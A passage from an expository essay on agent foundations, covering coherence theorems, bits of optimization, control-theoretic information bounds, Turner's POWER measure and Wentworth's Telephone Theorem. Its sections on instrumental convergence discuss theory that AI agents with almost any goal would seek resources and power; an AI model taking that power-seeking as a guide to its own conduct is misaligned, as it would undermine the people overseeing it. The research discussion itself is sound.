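3. Under an optimal policy, V(A, t) is the value of the final state that the policy reaches from A, and likewise for B. Those two final states therefore have equal value.
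4. These equalities form chains: if X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z. If the chains connect all the final states, every value is the same.
5. If they don't, put the final states that must be equal into groups. The policy's other choices rank some groups above others, and never in a circle, because a circle would have forced those groups to be equal. Number the groups in order, and the policy is optimal for those numbers.

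The theorem distinguishes the rock in the previous section from the machine. If the rock has only one possible next state, sitting still is optimal under any values. The machine could have moved the lever anywhere, so its stillness counts as inconsistent. This distinction depends on a list of options, and the theorem does not address whether a physical system has options at all.

How many patterns the theorem excludes depends on whether final positions may tie. On its last move the machine has three choices in each of three positions, which makes 27 patterns. If we allow ties, the theorem excludes only the 6 patterns that lead from the three positions to three different ones. If we don't, it excludes 24, because the machine must always go to the single best position. With ten positions, it excludes about one pattern in 2,756 if we allow ties, and all but 10 of the ten billion patterns if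 we don't.

### Checking stored values without knowing the goal

Wentworth's companion essay, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, reaches the same recursion but starts from caches. A cache stores results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. If a cache of Fibonacci numbers has 3, 5 and 11 in consecutive places, a programmer can tell there is an error without looking at the rest, because 3 and 5 make 8.

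The essay applies this to a game. A player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns in which to change it, and only the last number scores. On each turn the player can double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. From 23 these moves lead to 23 (which isn't divisible by 5, so doubling does nothing), 25, 22 and 70. A correct cache must therefore satisfy

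V(23, 5) = max[V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6)]

This holds whether the player wants high numbers, low numbers or primes. The goal fixes the values at the last turn, while the relations between earlier values depend only on the rules of the game. Such a relation is called a Bellman equation. Someone who could read a system's stored values and knew its environment could check the equations without knowing what the system was for. According to Wentworth, a system that acts on values which violate them doesn't maximize any utility function over final states. (Strictly, an error that never affected a choice would do no harm.)

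Most systems don't have a readable cache, so the essay turns to behaviour. Suppose a system always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie, even though it could keep what it has. If it chooses at random between options of equal value, these swaps show strict preferences that form a circle, and no assignment of values can fit them. If it may instead choose in any way between such options, the three foods must have equal value to it, though it could still care about other things. Enough of these circles would mean that it values everything equally. Unlike the pizza buyer, this system pays nothing for its swaps, so an observer can find the inconsistency without a measuring stick.

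### What takes the place of the resource

The toy theorem replaces the resource with a description of the final states, a delay during which nothing has value in itself, and a map of which states can lead to which others.

Without the delay, the result is trivial again. Suppose the machine also earns 10 points each time it leaves the lever alone. Starting on the left, it gets 20 + 3 = 23 for staying twice and at most 10 + 5 = 15 for moving to the middle. Always staying is now optimal for final values of 3, 5 and 4. Large enough rewards along the way can make any policy optimal. Similarly, any set of stored values satisfies the recursion if the reward for each step is the stored value of the present state minus that of the next.

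Wentworth compares coherence to the constraints on electric fields. Any field can arise from some arrangement of charges, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges. Similarly, coherence restricts behaviour only over periods without rewards. He infers that if an incoherent system maximizes anything, its aims must be mostly short-range. This answers the triviality objection better than the theorems in the previous section could, because it explains why the rock's utility function is uninteresting.

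The description of the final states is harder to justify. Suppose a contestant takes prize A after entering by the front door and prize B after entering by the side door, though both prizes are available either way. These choices are inconsistent if the final state consists only of the prize, but consistent if it also includes which door was used. If every state contained its whole history, no two routes would lead to the same state, and any policy would be optimal for some unequal values.

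Exact physical states come close to this. Steven Byrnes, who took part in the discussion of the theorem, observed that the laws of physics are unitary, so the exact present state determines the past. A preference for never using one's little finger is therefore equivalent, in principle, to some absurdly complicated preference about the positions and speeds of molecules decades later. Byrnes considers this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many routes lead to the same result. Wentworth agreed that the point was technically correct, and added that his theorem assumes the agent sees the entire state, which no real agent does at the level of molecules.

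This matters for the measuring-stick problem. If someone has only the exact states of a simulated world with laws like these, almost any behaviour passes the test until they decide which differences to ignore, which is the difficulty Ngo raised with his traveller. Wentworth says the theorem needs only a notion of space and time, which is a much weaker assumption than a notion of resources. That seems right about the delay, but someone who knows that the goal lies far in the future must still decide which details of that future count.

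### Uncertainty, conduct and gaps

Wentworth calls the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. Random transitions would be easy to add. But if the policy can't see the whole current state, the proof fails, because it no longer makes sense to assign values to earlier states. The system might also alter the world to store information for later, and an observer would ideally infer the system's probabilities as well as its values. Imperfect optimization is less of a problem, because if a policy always comes within a small margin of the best result, inconsistent choices imply that two values are nearly equal.

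Byrnes's main objection is that many agents care about more than how things end. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* distinguishes preferences about future states from other preferences. He gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour and integrity throughout. If Bob works extra shifts to pay off his debt but refuses to clear it at once by cheating a friend, he sometimes gets out of debt when he can and sometimes doesn't. His choices then look inconsistent if the final state is just the size of his debt. An observer could add "has cheated a friend" to the final state, but only after guessing what matters to Bob. Unlike a rock, Bob plans for the long term, so failing the test doesn't show that a system lacks goals.

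The theorem only partly answers Thornley. It doesn't assume complete preferences, and it connects a failure to maximize with a loss. Whichever unequal values we choose, a policy that fails the test does worse than it could have from at least one state. But an observer picks these values, and the agent may hold none of them. If an agent has a preferential gap between the egg and the album and always keeps whichever it has, the theorem treats it as indifferent.

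Thornley's policy also requires memory. An agent with the album refuses the scratched egg if it has turned down the perfect one, and may accept it otherwise. Wentworth's policies depend only on the time and the current state, so including Thornley's agent would mean making its memory part of the state. If the memory lasts to the end, the two cases lead to different final states and the inconsistency disappears. So the theorem gives no reason to think that agents with gaps must waste anything by their own standards.

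Like the money pump, the theorem gives an observer at most a ranking of outcomes. To learn how much Bob values his honour, the observer would still have to see what Bob gives up for it.

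## Measures of influence: bits of optimization and average achievable value

Money, energy and water are things an agent holds. An observer with no list of such things could try to measure what an agent can bring about, and treat that capacity as the resource. Wentworth measures how far an agent shifts the probabilities of distant events. Alexander Turner and colleagues ask how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over many goals it might have.

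### Optimization at a distance

Tipping the marble's box applied two bits of optimization, because it left the marble only a quarter as many slots. But this measure gives a rock too high a score. Compared with a reference distribution in which the rock might be anywhere in a field, a rock that stays in one spot applies many bits of optimization to itself.

Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (2022) describes a version of this problem and two others. One is that a human body touches the world through its whole skin, and molecules of hair constantly hit molecules of air, but nobody would call those collisions actions. The other is that people can change what they count as part of themselves. A driver often identifies with the car, and someone who loses a limb stops identifying with it. Wentworth addresses all three problems by counting only a system's effects on things far away from it.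 He represents the world as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and calls two parts of the graph far apart when many layers of variables lie between them. For someone planning a party for next month, the layers might be the states of the world on each day until then.

A rock in the corner of a room barely changes the rest of the room, whereas a child left alone with a bowl of sweets soon empties it. Many layers away, the collisions between hair and air matter only through a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure (this is the Telephone Theorem, which the next section explains). The agent's exact boundary also matters less at a distance, because someone across town would see the same effects whether we take the agent to be the driver or the driver and the car together.

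A bacterium looks like a counterexample, since it swims toward food that is right beside it. Wentworth replies that it is optimizing its own future state, which is far away in time. He also considers an objection from dynamic programming. A system that maximizes the expected utility u of a distant outcome X also maximizes a utility function over its own actions, namely

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

which is the utility to expect from taking action A. So optimizing something distant is always equivalent to optimizing something nearby. But the reverse often fails, and this is why distance excludes the rock.

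It doesn't exclude everything it should. One commenter imagined a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock. The rock then has distant effects, but only because the person acts on its state. Wentworth replied that he was offering only necessary conditions. He added that another, which he had not yet covered, is that the optimization should survive changes in the environment. Another commenter, Leon Lang, asked about a laser beam that carries the text of the Bible into empty space and never hits anything. The text survives over any distance, and Lang thought this probably counts as optimization, though the beam steers nothing except its own later state.

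### Bits can only be lost on the way

Wentworth proved in 2022 that a system can't apply more bits to a distant target than it applies to its own direct outputs. Let A be the outputs and M₁, M₂ and so on the layers between them and the target, with each layer depending only on the one before. P gives the probabilities with the optimizer at work, and Q gives the reference probabilities. The optimizer changes only how A is distributed, so each layer produces the next by the same rules under P and Q. Then, with A as layer M₀,

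D(P[Mᵢ₊₁] ‖ Q[Mᵢ₊₁]) ≤ D(P[Mᵢ] ‖ Q[Mᵢ])

The proof works out one quantity in two ways.

1. The KL divergence for a pair of variables equals the divergence for one of them plus the average divergence for the other once we know the first.
2. Apply this to two neighbouring layers, starting with the nearer one. Once we know the nearer layer, the farther one has the same probabilities under P and Q, so the second part is zero. The divergence for the pair therefore equals the divergence for the nearer layer.
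3. Now start with the farther layer. The divergence for the pair equals the divergence for the farther layer plus something that can't be negative.
4. The farther layer's divergence is therefore no greater than the nearer layer's. Repeating the argument layer by layer leads back to A.

To see the loss in numbers, suppose that a lamp lights when the marble is in the bottom row, except that it gives the wrong signal one time in ten. If nobody tips the box, the lamp is on with probability ¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.3. After the tipping, the probability is 0.9. The tipping therefore applies

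0.9 log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.7) ≈ 1.15 bits

to the lamp, compared with 2 bits to the marble. If a guard writes down whether the lamp is on, and also makes a mistake one time in ten, the tipping applies only about 0.70 bits to the note. A lamp that responded to the marble's column instead of its row would get none at all, since tipping leaves the four columns equally likely.

Wentworth's theorem puts a definite limit on influence. In one commenter's example, an online game accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second, so a player enters 36 million bits in an hour. Compared with random key presses, no strategy can apply more than 36 million bits of optimization to anything in the game. If the player can reliably make every character die, random key presses would do it with a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000.

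That limit excludes very little, since even a short message can have enormous effects. Another commenter pointed out that a few lines of code might be enough to start a superintelligence that rearranges the world. Wentworth agreed that this would take few bits, but noted that the sender couldn't then choose the superintelligence's aim. Choosing among many possible aims would take more bits.

### What the count depends on

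The choice of reference distribution can change the count greatly. If the box already leaned so that the marble had an even chance of being in the bottom row, tipping it would apply only one bit to the row, although the marble would end up in the same place. In the game, a natural reference is that nobody touches the keyboard. Any key press then has zero probability, so a single one counts as infinitely many bits. Wentworth lists several other references for a trained neural network or a search program, such as uniformly random outputs, the outputs of an untrained network, or the first outputs that the search tried, and each gives the bits a different meaning.

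In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, though he can't predict any of the turns. Compared with a driver who turns at random, the friend has applied many bits of optimization. Abram Demski objects that the random driver doesn't reflect what Yudkowsky believes, because Yudkowsky expects to arrive whichever way his friend turns. To construct this reference, Yudkowsky has to forget that his friend is an agent and remember everything else. Demski suspects that a program would need an agent detector to do this. Someone with a simulated world could instead replace part of it with random contents and run it again, which requires no detector but does require somebody to choose the part.

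Bits have some of the additivity that a measuring stick needs. If a system has ten binary outputs, each a fair coin toss under the reference, it can apply at most 10 bits in all. If two distant targets are independent under the reference, the bits applied to one plus the bits applied to the other also can't exceed 10. Using 7 bits on one target leaves at most 3 for the other, much as with money.

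But the sum is exact only if the targets are also independent when the optimizer acts. Suppose an optimizer makes two fair coins always match but leaves each equally likely to land heads or tails. It applies no bits to either coin and one bit to the pair, so the sum is too low. If the reference itself links the targets, the sum can be too high. When two coins are glued together, turning both to heads applies one bit to each coin but only one to the pair.

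Bits of optimization also don't depend on what anybody wants. If a player tips the box hoping to get the marble into the top row, but the marble rolls to the bottom, the tip still counts as two bits. So an observer who wants to learn about goals from bits needs a measure that accounts for preferences.

### Measures that respect utility

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* contains an early proposal. Take all the outcomes that the agent considers at least as good as the one it achieved, find their total probability under the reference, and convert this into bits:

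−log₂ Q(outcomes at least as good as x)

Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits of optimization. A one-in-a-trillion result counts as about 40 bits, and Yudkowsky thinks most optimization processes do far better than that. For example, randomly rearranging a book's letters would take many more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

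This measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it can give a higher score to an action with lower expected utility. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the reference and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores −log₂(2/3), about 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the worst and the best has an expected utility of 2, but it scores an average of 0.79 bits.

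*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* brings in the sizes of the utilities. Given a utility function u over a finite set of outcomes, Wentworth constructs a probability distribution M that favours outcomes with high utility. In base 2,

M(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A code designed for M uses −log₂ M(x) = log₂ Z − u(x) bits to record outcome x. Since Z is fixed, maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average length of the record. With pizza utilities of 1, 2 and 3, M gives the toppings probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The records take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits, so each extra unit of utility saves exactly one bit.

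Daniel Kokotajlo wondered how this could work for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, since that agent has no best outcome but a record can't be shorter than zero bits. Rohin Shah answered that a world with room for more paperclips takes more bits to describe before anyone has optimized it. Optimization might cut the record from 100 bits to 1 if there is room for 10 paperclips, and from 10^101 bits to 1 if there is room for 10^100. For an infinite world, Wentworth leaves out the infinite constant and compares only differences in length.

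*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) raises the more serious objection that the bits saved are just units of expected utility. Doubling every utility therefore doubles the bits the agent appears to apply, without changing its choices. With pizza utilities of 2, 4 and 6, each step up the ranking saves two bits. The equivalence between utility and description length holds, but it does not give an observer an outside scale.

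A follow-up essay asked whether any measure could do better, and listed six properties that one might want:

- It changes continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves it unchanged.
- Adding the same number to every utility leaves it unchanged.
- It is zero if expected utility is the same as under the reference.
- It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
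- For a random mixture of two actions, it is the weighted average of the scores of the two.

There are measures with all six properties, but every one of them is just expected utility with a chosen zero and a chosen unit. The last property makes the score an average of values attached to single outcomes. The fifth then requires those values to rank gambles in the same order as u, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that only a rescaled version of u does this. One such measure is

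(expected utility under the action − expected utility under the reference) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

for two fixed outcomes x₁ and x₂ with different utilities. It amounts to a ruler marked at two outcomes that somebody has selected. If two agents feel differently about those outcomes, the ruler has a different length for each of them.

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the property about mixtures. His measure starts with the KL divergence, which measures how much an action disturbs the world, for better or worse. The agent gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have produced an equally good result. A storm that rearranges a city without leaving anyone better off therefore scores zero, however many bits of disturbance it causes.

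Readers disagreed about whether a measure should follow utility. One reader gave the example of someone who wants to maximize income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, but it isn't obvious that the robbery takes less optimization. This is a conflict between difficulty and value. Raw bits and Yudkowsky's measure are closer to difficulty, but what an agent is willing to give up resources for depends on value.

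### What an agent gains by looking

An agent can usually steer better if it can see, and a theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd limits how much better. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compare a controller that acts without regard to a system's state with one that acts on information about it. Let X be the system's initial state, X′ its final state, and C the controller's action. The mutual information I(X; C) is the number of bits that knowing C saves, on average, in recording X. If ΔH is the amount by which control reduces the system's entropy, then

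ΔH (sighted) ≤ ΔH (best blind) + I(X; C)

Each bit of information lets a controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what a blind controller could remove. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) gives the idea behind a simple proof. A sighted controller is equivalent to a collection of blind ones, each acting on the states that remain possible after one particular observation.

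1. Consider only the cases in which the controller takes a particular action c. In these cases it does exactly what a blind controller would do that always took action c, only with a narrower range of initial states. It therefore can't reduce entropy by more than the best blind controller could.
2. Averaging over the actions gives H(X | C) − H(X′ | C) ≤ ΔH (best blind).
3. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C).
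4. The sighted reduction H(X) − H(X′) is therefore at most H(X) − H(X | C) + ΔH (best blind), and H(X) − H(X | C) is the mutual information.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a single bit that the controller can flip or leave alone. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a blind controller can't make it more predictable. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 and always end with 0. It uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows. In a chaotic system, where small uncertainties keep growing, a controller has to keep observing to prevent its uncertainty from increasing. If the uncertainty doubles at every step, this takes at least one bit of information per step.

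The theorem also provides a test. If a system reduces entropy by more than any blind controller could, it must have information about its surroundings. A rock fails this test. But the test is often weak, because the blind controller can start from whichever initial distribution gives it the largest reduction. Suppose a lock has a five-bit combination, and entering the right combination resets it to 00000, while a wrong entry changes nothing. A controller that sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. A blind controller can reduce it by 1 bit if it starts from a distribution split evenly between 00000 and 11111. The theorem therefore guarantees only 5 − 2.83 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information, though the controller has four.

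Low entropy isn't always what an agent wants, either. Suppose it rains half the time, and someone wants to go out suitably dressed for the weather. A person who succeeds 99% of the time must have at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather. But someone who always stays home makes it completely predictable whether they go out suitably dressed, so we can't infer from the entropy bound that a successful person has looked outside. Simply replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't help, because the blind controller could choose the most favourable starting state and the best action for it, and no sighted controller can improve on that.

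Adding up the information across decisions is also hard. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version of the theorem very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy's total gain is no greater than the sum of the information it uses at each step. Other strategies may exceed that sum, because the sum leaves out what a controller remembers from earlier measurements.

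### One bit that unlocks many

Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits lets a system apply at most n more bits of optimization. He made this precise using communication theory. The system receives a random goal and chooses its actions based on the goal and its observations, and the measure is how many bits about the goal someone could learn from the outcome. This number measures how wide a range of outcomes the system can choose from, whereas Touchette and Lloyd's quantity measures how narrow the final distribution is.

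A counterexample soon turned up in which observing 50 bits adds far more than 50 bits of optimization. Suppose a system can set a million bits of the outcome, but only if it enters a random 50-bit password, and otherwise the outcome is zero. If it has to guess the password, it controls about 2^−50 × 1,000,000 bits on average, roughly a billionth of a bit, but if it sees the password, it controls the full million.

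Observing a single bit can add about 500 bits of control. In one example, a system chooses a number 1,001 bits long, and a coin toss decides whether only even or only odd numbers get through. Any other number turns into zero. A system that sees the coin can send any of 2^1000 numbers, which gives it 1,000 bits of control. A system that doesn't see it gets through half the time and has only about 500. Wentworth then guessed that one observed bit could at most roughly double a system's control, but a bit can also raise control from zero bits to one, and doubling zero gives zero.

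This is a problem for using information as a measuring stick. In the password example, the first bit of the password adds less than a billionth of a bit of control, and the fiftieth adds about 500,000 bits. An agent that gives up far more resources for one bit of information than for another may be valuing both correctly. One reader suggested that the conjecture might still hold for the world as a whole, since a lock works only because someone has arranged the world around it. Wentworth found it hard to state a nontrivial bound of this kind, because the agent's own policy is part of the world.

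Bits of optimization therefore meet some of the five criteria. A program can calculate them from physics, given a boundary and a reference distribution, and they add when the targets are independent. Extra capacity to apply them never makes an agent worse off, because the agent can leave it unused. But the reference distribution may presuppose an agent, and although the bits measure what a system changed, they don't measure what it was willing to give up for the change.

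### Resources as whatever helps with many goals

A different approach starts from the observation that some things are useful for almost any purpose. Steve Omohundro argued that AI agents with almost any goal would share basic drives, such as acquiring resources. Nick Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes these drives as tending to increase an agent's general influence and freedom of action.

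Wentworth's 2022 essay on the measuring stick relies on this thesis to address utility functions that don't increase with resources. He argues that we care about systems that steer some part of the world into a small set of states, and that money and energy help with this for a very wide range of goals. Using resources as the measuring stick therefore leaves out some utility maximizers, like the rock, but few that we would want to know about. Leon Lang objected that a person's goals might not involve transforming the world on a large scale, so they may waste a lot of energy and still get everything they want.

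*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of the thesis. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent chooses an action in each region at each step. Actions can use up resources from a common pool and add new ones to it. The agent's utility is the sum of one term per region. For some regions the term is constant, so the agent doesn't care what happens there.

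In the model, an agent interferes with a region it is indifferent to if it can use that region to gain something for the regions it cares about, and otherwise leaves it alone. Suppose an agent cares only about the number of chairs in a workshop. It can use one unit of fuel to get enough wood for five chairs from a forest, or to make one chair in the workshop. The best plan then includes cutting down trees. If the same fuel would make six chairs in the workshop, the agent has no reason to touch the trees.

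It also follows that a larger pool of resources is never worse, because the agent can still carry out every plan that it could with a smaller one. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares take the list of resources and the amounts that each action uses as given. Their model explains why an agent would want resources, but we can't use it to identify the resources in an unfamiliar physics. It suggests defining a resource as whatever makes more plans possible.

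### POWER

Turner and colleagues defined a quantity along these lines in 2021 and called it POWER. They start with a Markov decision process and a probability distribution over reward functions, each of which gives every state a number. For a given reward function R, let V(s) be the highest total reward that an agent can get starting from state s, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. Then

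POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't do anything about it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

In the simplest case, the agent moves from s to one of n end states and stays there for good. The formula then reduces to the average value of the best end state. Suppose that the values of the end states are independent and that each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best value is below x only if all n values are, which has probability xⁿ. The average of the best value is therefore

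∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

A lever that a machine can move to any of three positions gives the machine a POWER of 3/4. A jammed lever gives it 1/2, the same as it would get by chance.

| End states within reach | POWER | Bits needed to pick one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 4 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 8 |

Bits of optimization add across separate choices, but POWER doesn't. Someone who can make two separate choices, each among 16 options, can reach 256 combinations. The number of bits goes from 4 for one choice to 8 for both, while POWER rises from 0.941 to only 0.996 if each combination has its own independent value. In this simple case the number of bits is log₂(POWER/(1 − POWER)), so a rescaled version of POWER equals the most optimization that the agent can apply, compared with a random choice of end state.

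More POWER is better on average, though not for every goal. Suppose one door leads to a single end state and another leads to three. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so the second door is the right choice for three quarters of goals. An agent whose favourite is behind the first door should take that door, even though this leaves it with less POWER.

An observer can learn the order of an agent's preferences from what it does with its POWER, but not how strong those preferences are. If the agent goes through the first door, it must like that end state at least as much as the other three. But the POWER it gives up depends on how many options it closes off, not on how much it prefers the one it takes. A buyer who slightly prefers anchovy to two other toppings gives up as much POWER as one who can't stand the other two.

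### Whether a distribution over goals assumes an agent

A distribution over goals need not be an assumption about agents. A program can assign random numbers to the end states of a simulated world without information about whether anything in that world has a goal. The two-door example doesn't need a distribution at all. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values to the end states, and in 18 of them the highest value is behind the door with three end states. Turner and colleagues use this kind of counting to prove that keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions.

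The counting assumes that the end states are the right things to count. Suppose the right-hand position of the lever also has a dial with 98 settings, which the machine can choose freely. If each setting is a different outcome, there are 100 outcomes, and the right-hand position is best for 98% of goals. If an observer ignores the dial, there are three outcomes, and the right-hand position is best for a third of goals. Physics alone doesn't determine whether the dial settings should count as different outcomes.

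POWER also depends on which goals are considered. Suppose the machine can send its motor one of three commands at each of two steps, even when the lever is jammed. If goals rank sequences of commands instead of positions, the machine can choose among nine sequences, so its POWER is 9/10 whether or not the lever can move. The rankings of whole histories that made the coherence theorems trivial would also make POWER useless here. To exclude them, somebody has to decide which goals are worth considering, and the natural reason to exclude them is that the agents we care about don't have such goals.

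In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad describes instrumental convergence as the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it. He examines what the theorems imply about the danger from artificial intelligence, which depends partly on whether real systems would pursue power. A measuring stick requires only that power be useful, because the observer uses the stick to find out whether a particular system pursues power efficiently.

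The options are a bigger difficulty than the goals. If the laws of a simulated world are deterministic, each complete state leads to exactly one end state, so n is 1 and everything has a POWER of 1/2. To get any other value, an observer has to treat part of the world as free to vary. They could do this for any part by setting it to each of its possible states and running the simulation. But then a light switch would count as having at least as much control over the lamp as the person who flips it.

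## Resources as the summaries that connect distant decisions

Wentworth's own answer to the measuring-stick problem starts from the fact that most decisions have very little to do with each other. *Distributed Decisions* (2022) describes a company with an assembly line in Shenzhen and a shop in upstate New York. The cashier needs to know almost nothing about station 13 on the assembly line. But if the company spends an extra 10 cents per item at station 13, the cashier has to charge customers about 10 cents more. And if the line shuts down for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the company's shops have to sell 10,000 fewer.

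Only a small summary of what happens at the station matters at the till, namely how much money the station used and how many items it made. Wentworth proposes that the parts of such summaries are roughly the resources. He reaches the same answer by considering optimization at a distance, where an agent's target is far from its actions. The actions then affect the target only through a small summary, and the parts of that summary are again the resources.

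The derivation of prices had the problem that an observer could excuse any waste by adding more goods. A short list of resources would prevent this. If money and items are the only goods that connect a thousand local decisions, one set of prices for them has to fit every decision. The marketing department, for example, has to act as if it had a utility function over ads, because otherwise it could run the same ads for less money.

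In the example, the link between items made and items sold is more physical than the link between the extra 10 cents and the price. Once old stock runs out, the shops can't sell items that nobody made, whatever the company wants. But the extra 10 cents affects the price only if the company wants to protect its profit margin. A company that cared more about its market share might leave the price alone. A program that used only the physics could find the first link, but it would need some information about the company's goals to predict the price.

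### Deciding with local information

A company's employees know different things, so we can't describe the company as a single mind that updates its beliefs as evidence comes in. Wentworth gives the example of some friends who want to watch a particular film. One checks Netflix while another looks through their parents' DVDs, and then the second friend checks Netflix too, not knowing that the first already has. One person who checked Netflix twice would be wasting effort by forgetting what they had learned, but for two people who are slow to reach each other, checking twice may be the quickest way to search.

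The friends can still maximize a shared expected utility. Let X be the outcome they care about and Y a piece of information that only one of them has. The shared objective is

E[u(X)] = Σ P(x, y) u(x)

where the sum covers every combination of x and y. As in the derivation of prices, a person who knows that Y = y can ignore the cases that their action doesn't affect, here those with any other value of Y. Dividing what is left by P(y) gives E[u(X) | Y = y], without changing which action is best.

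Suppose a shop can display either umbrellas or sun hats by the door. Umbrellas earn $200 more than hats on wet days, hats earn $100 more on dry days, and 30% of days are wet. If head office had to choose one display for every day, it would choose hats, which earn 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = $10 a day more on average. A manager who can see the rain can switch to umbrellas on wet days, which adds $200 on each of those days and raises the company's average by 0.3 × 200 = $60 a day. The manager makes the same choice whether they want to maximize the company's average or only today's earnings.

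Each person also has to guess how the others will act. If a group's decisions are jointly the best possible, each decision is also the best given what that person knows and what the others do. The reverse doesn't always hold. Two people who both want to move a heavy table may each stay seated because each expects the other to stay seated, which is the right choice given that expectation. So an observer who finds that every local decision is sensible can't conclude that the whole system is efficient.

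### What survives over long distances

To explain why the summaries should be small, Wentworth relies on *The Telephone Theorem*, a result he published in 2021. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose every player passes on the message's length correctly but mishears "dish" as "fish", or the reverse, one time in ten. If the length (short or long) and the word are chosen by separate fair coin tosses, the original message contains 2 bits. About 1.53 bits of this remain after one whisper and 1.008 after ten, when almost all the remaining information is the length.

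The general argument has four steps. Let M₀ be the original message and let M₁, M₂ and so on be the later messages, each of which depends only on the one before it.

1. The information that Mₙ contains about M₀ can't increase along the line, because each player knows only what the previous player said.
2. It can't fall below zero either, so it approaches some limit.
3. Near the limit, each step loses almost nothing. Any information that lasts must therefore pass through the later steps almost perfectly.
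4. If a step loses nothing, there are functions for which fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and their shared value contains everything that either message reveals about M₀.

*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves the last step for variables with finitely many values. It takes f to be the probabilities that a listener should assign to each possible original message. If Mₙ₊₁ is as informative about M₀ as Mₙ is, then a listener who hears both learns no more than one who hears either alone, so the two messages must lead to the same probabilities.

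In a physical system, the "messages" are layers of the world that separate the starting point from everything further away, such as shells of air around a hot toaster. Each layer has to be a Markov blanket, which means that the inside can affect the outside only through it. The layers can also be moments in time. In a box of gas, collisions soon scramble the details of the molecules' motion, and only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for long-term predictions. *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (Nate Soares, 2023) illustrates the appeal of this idea with the example of predicting the velocity of particle 57 after a long time. Someone who doesn't know the initial conditions well enough to simulate the whole history can do no better than a standard distribution based on the average energy, and a much more intelligent predictor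 would have to use energy too.

Information can survive in an average even when every copying step adds error. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match a first string, then two to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of about 1 cm in each cut. The typical error of an individual string grows with each round, reaching 4 cm after 16 rounds, when there are 65,536 strings. But the average length of those strings is typically within just under 1 cm of the original, and further rounds barely change that error.

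The theorem does not show that only a little information survives. Byrnes pointed out, in discussing the toy theorem, that if exact physical states determine the past, no information about the gas ever disappears. Daniel Filan raises this problem in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Wentworth answers that nobody inside the world can measure the exact state. In his example of a chaotic system, the first 10 binary digits of the state depend on the first 11 digits one step earlier and on the first 12 a step before that. An observer who can read only 10 digits soon becomes unable to predict anything that depends on the details. This explains well why people use summaries, but it requires anyone with a simulated world to choose how precisely each layer records the state.

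In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan make a related criticism of Wentworth's claim that it was "basically proven" that small summaries represent the information relevant far away. They reply that the theorems don't address the size of the summaries, and Wentworth has since agreed that his claim was too strong. They also object that the Telephone Theorem concerns an infinite limit, while the summaries people use matter over moderate distances. For example, how fast a gear turns matters to someone a few feet away, but not to someone in another galaxy. Soares adds that the theorem isn't the limit of any sensible statement about finite cases. Wentworth replied that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations.

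The information that survives over distance also depends on the direction. Filan imagines a house with two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Layers drawn along one beam give a different summary from layers drawn along the other. So money may connect one decision to a second while energy connects it to a third, and there need not be a single list of resources for the whole world.

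### Why the summaries might be sums

A measuring stick also has to be additive, and *Distributed Decisions* takes this from *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022). "Maxent" is short for maximum entropy. A maximum-entropy distribution is as spread out as possible given certain known averages. Wentworth's conjecture is that if someone knows only the summary s of a system with parts xᵢ, the probabilities of its detailed states usually have the form

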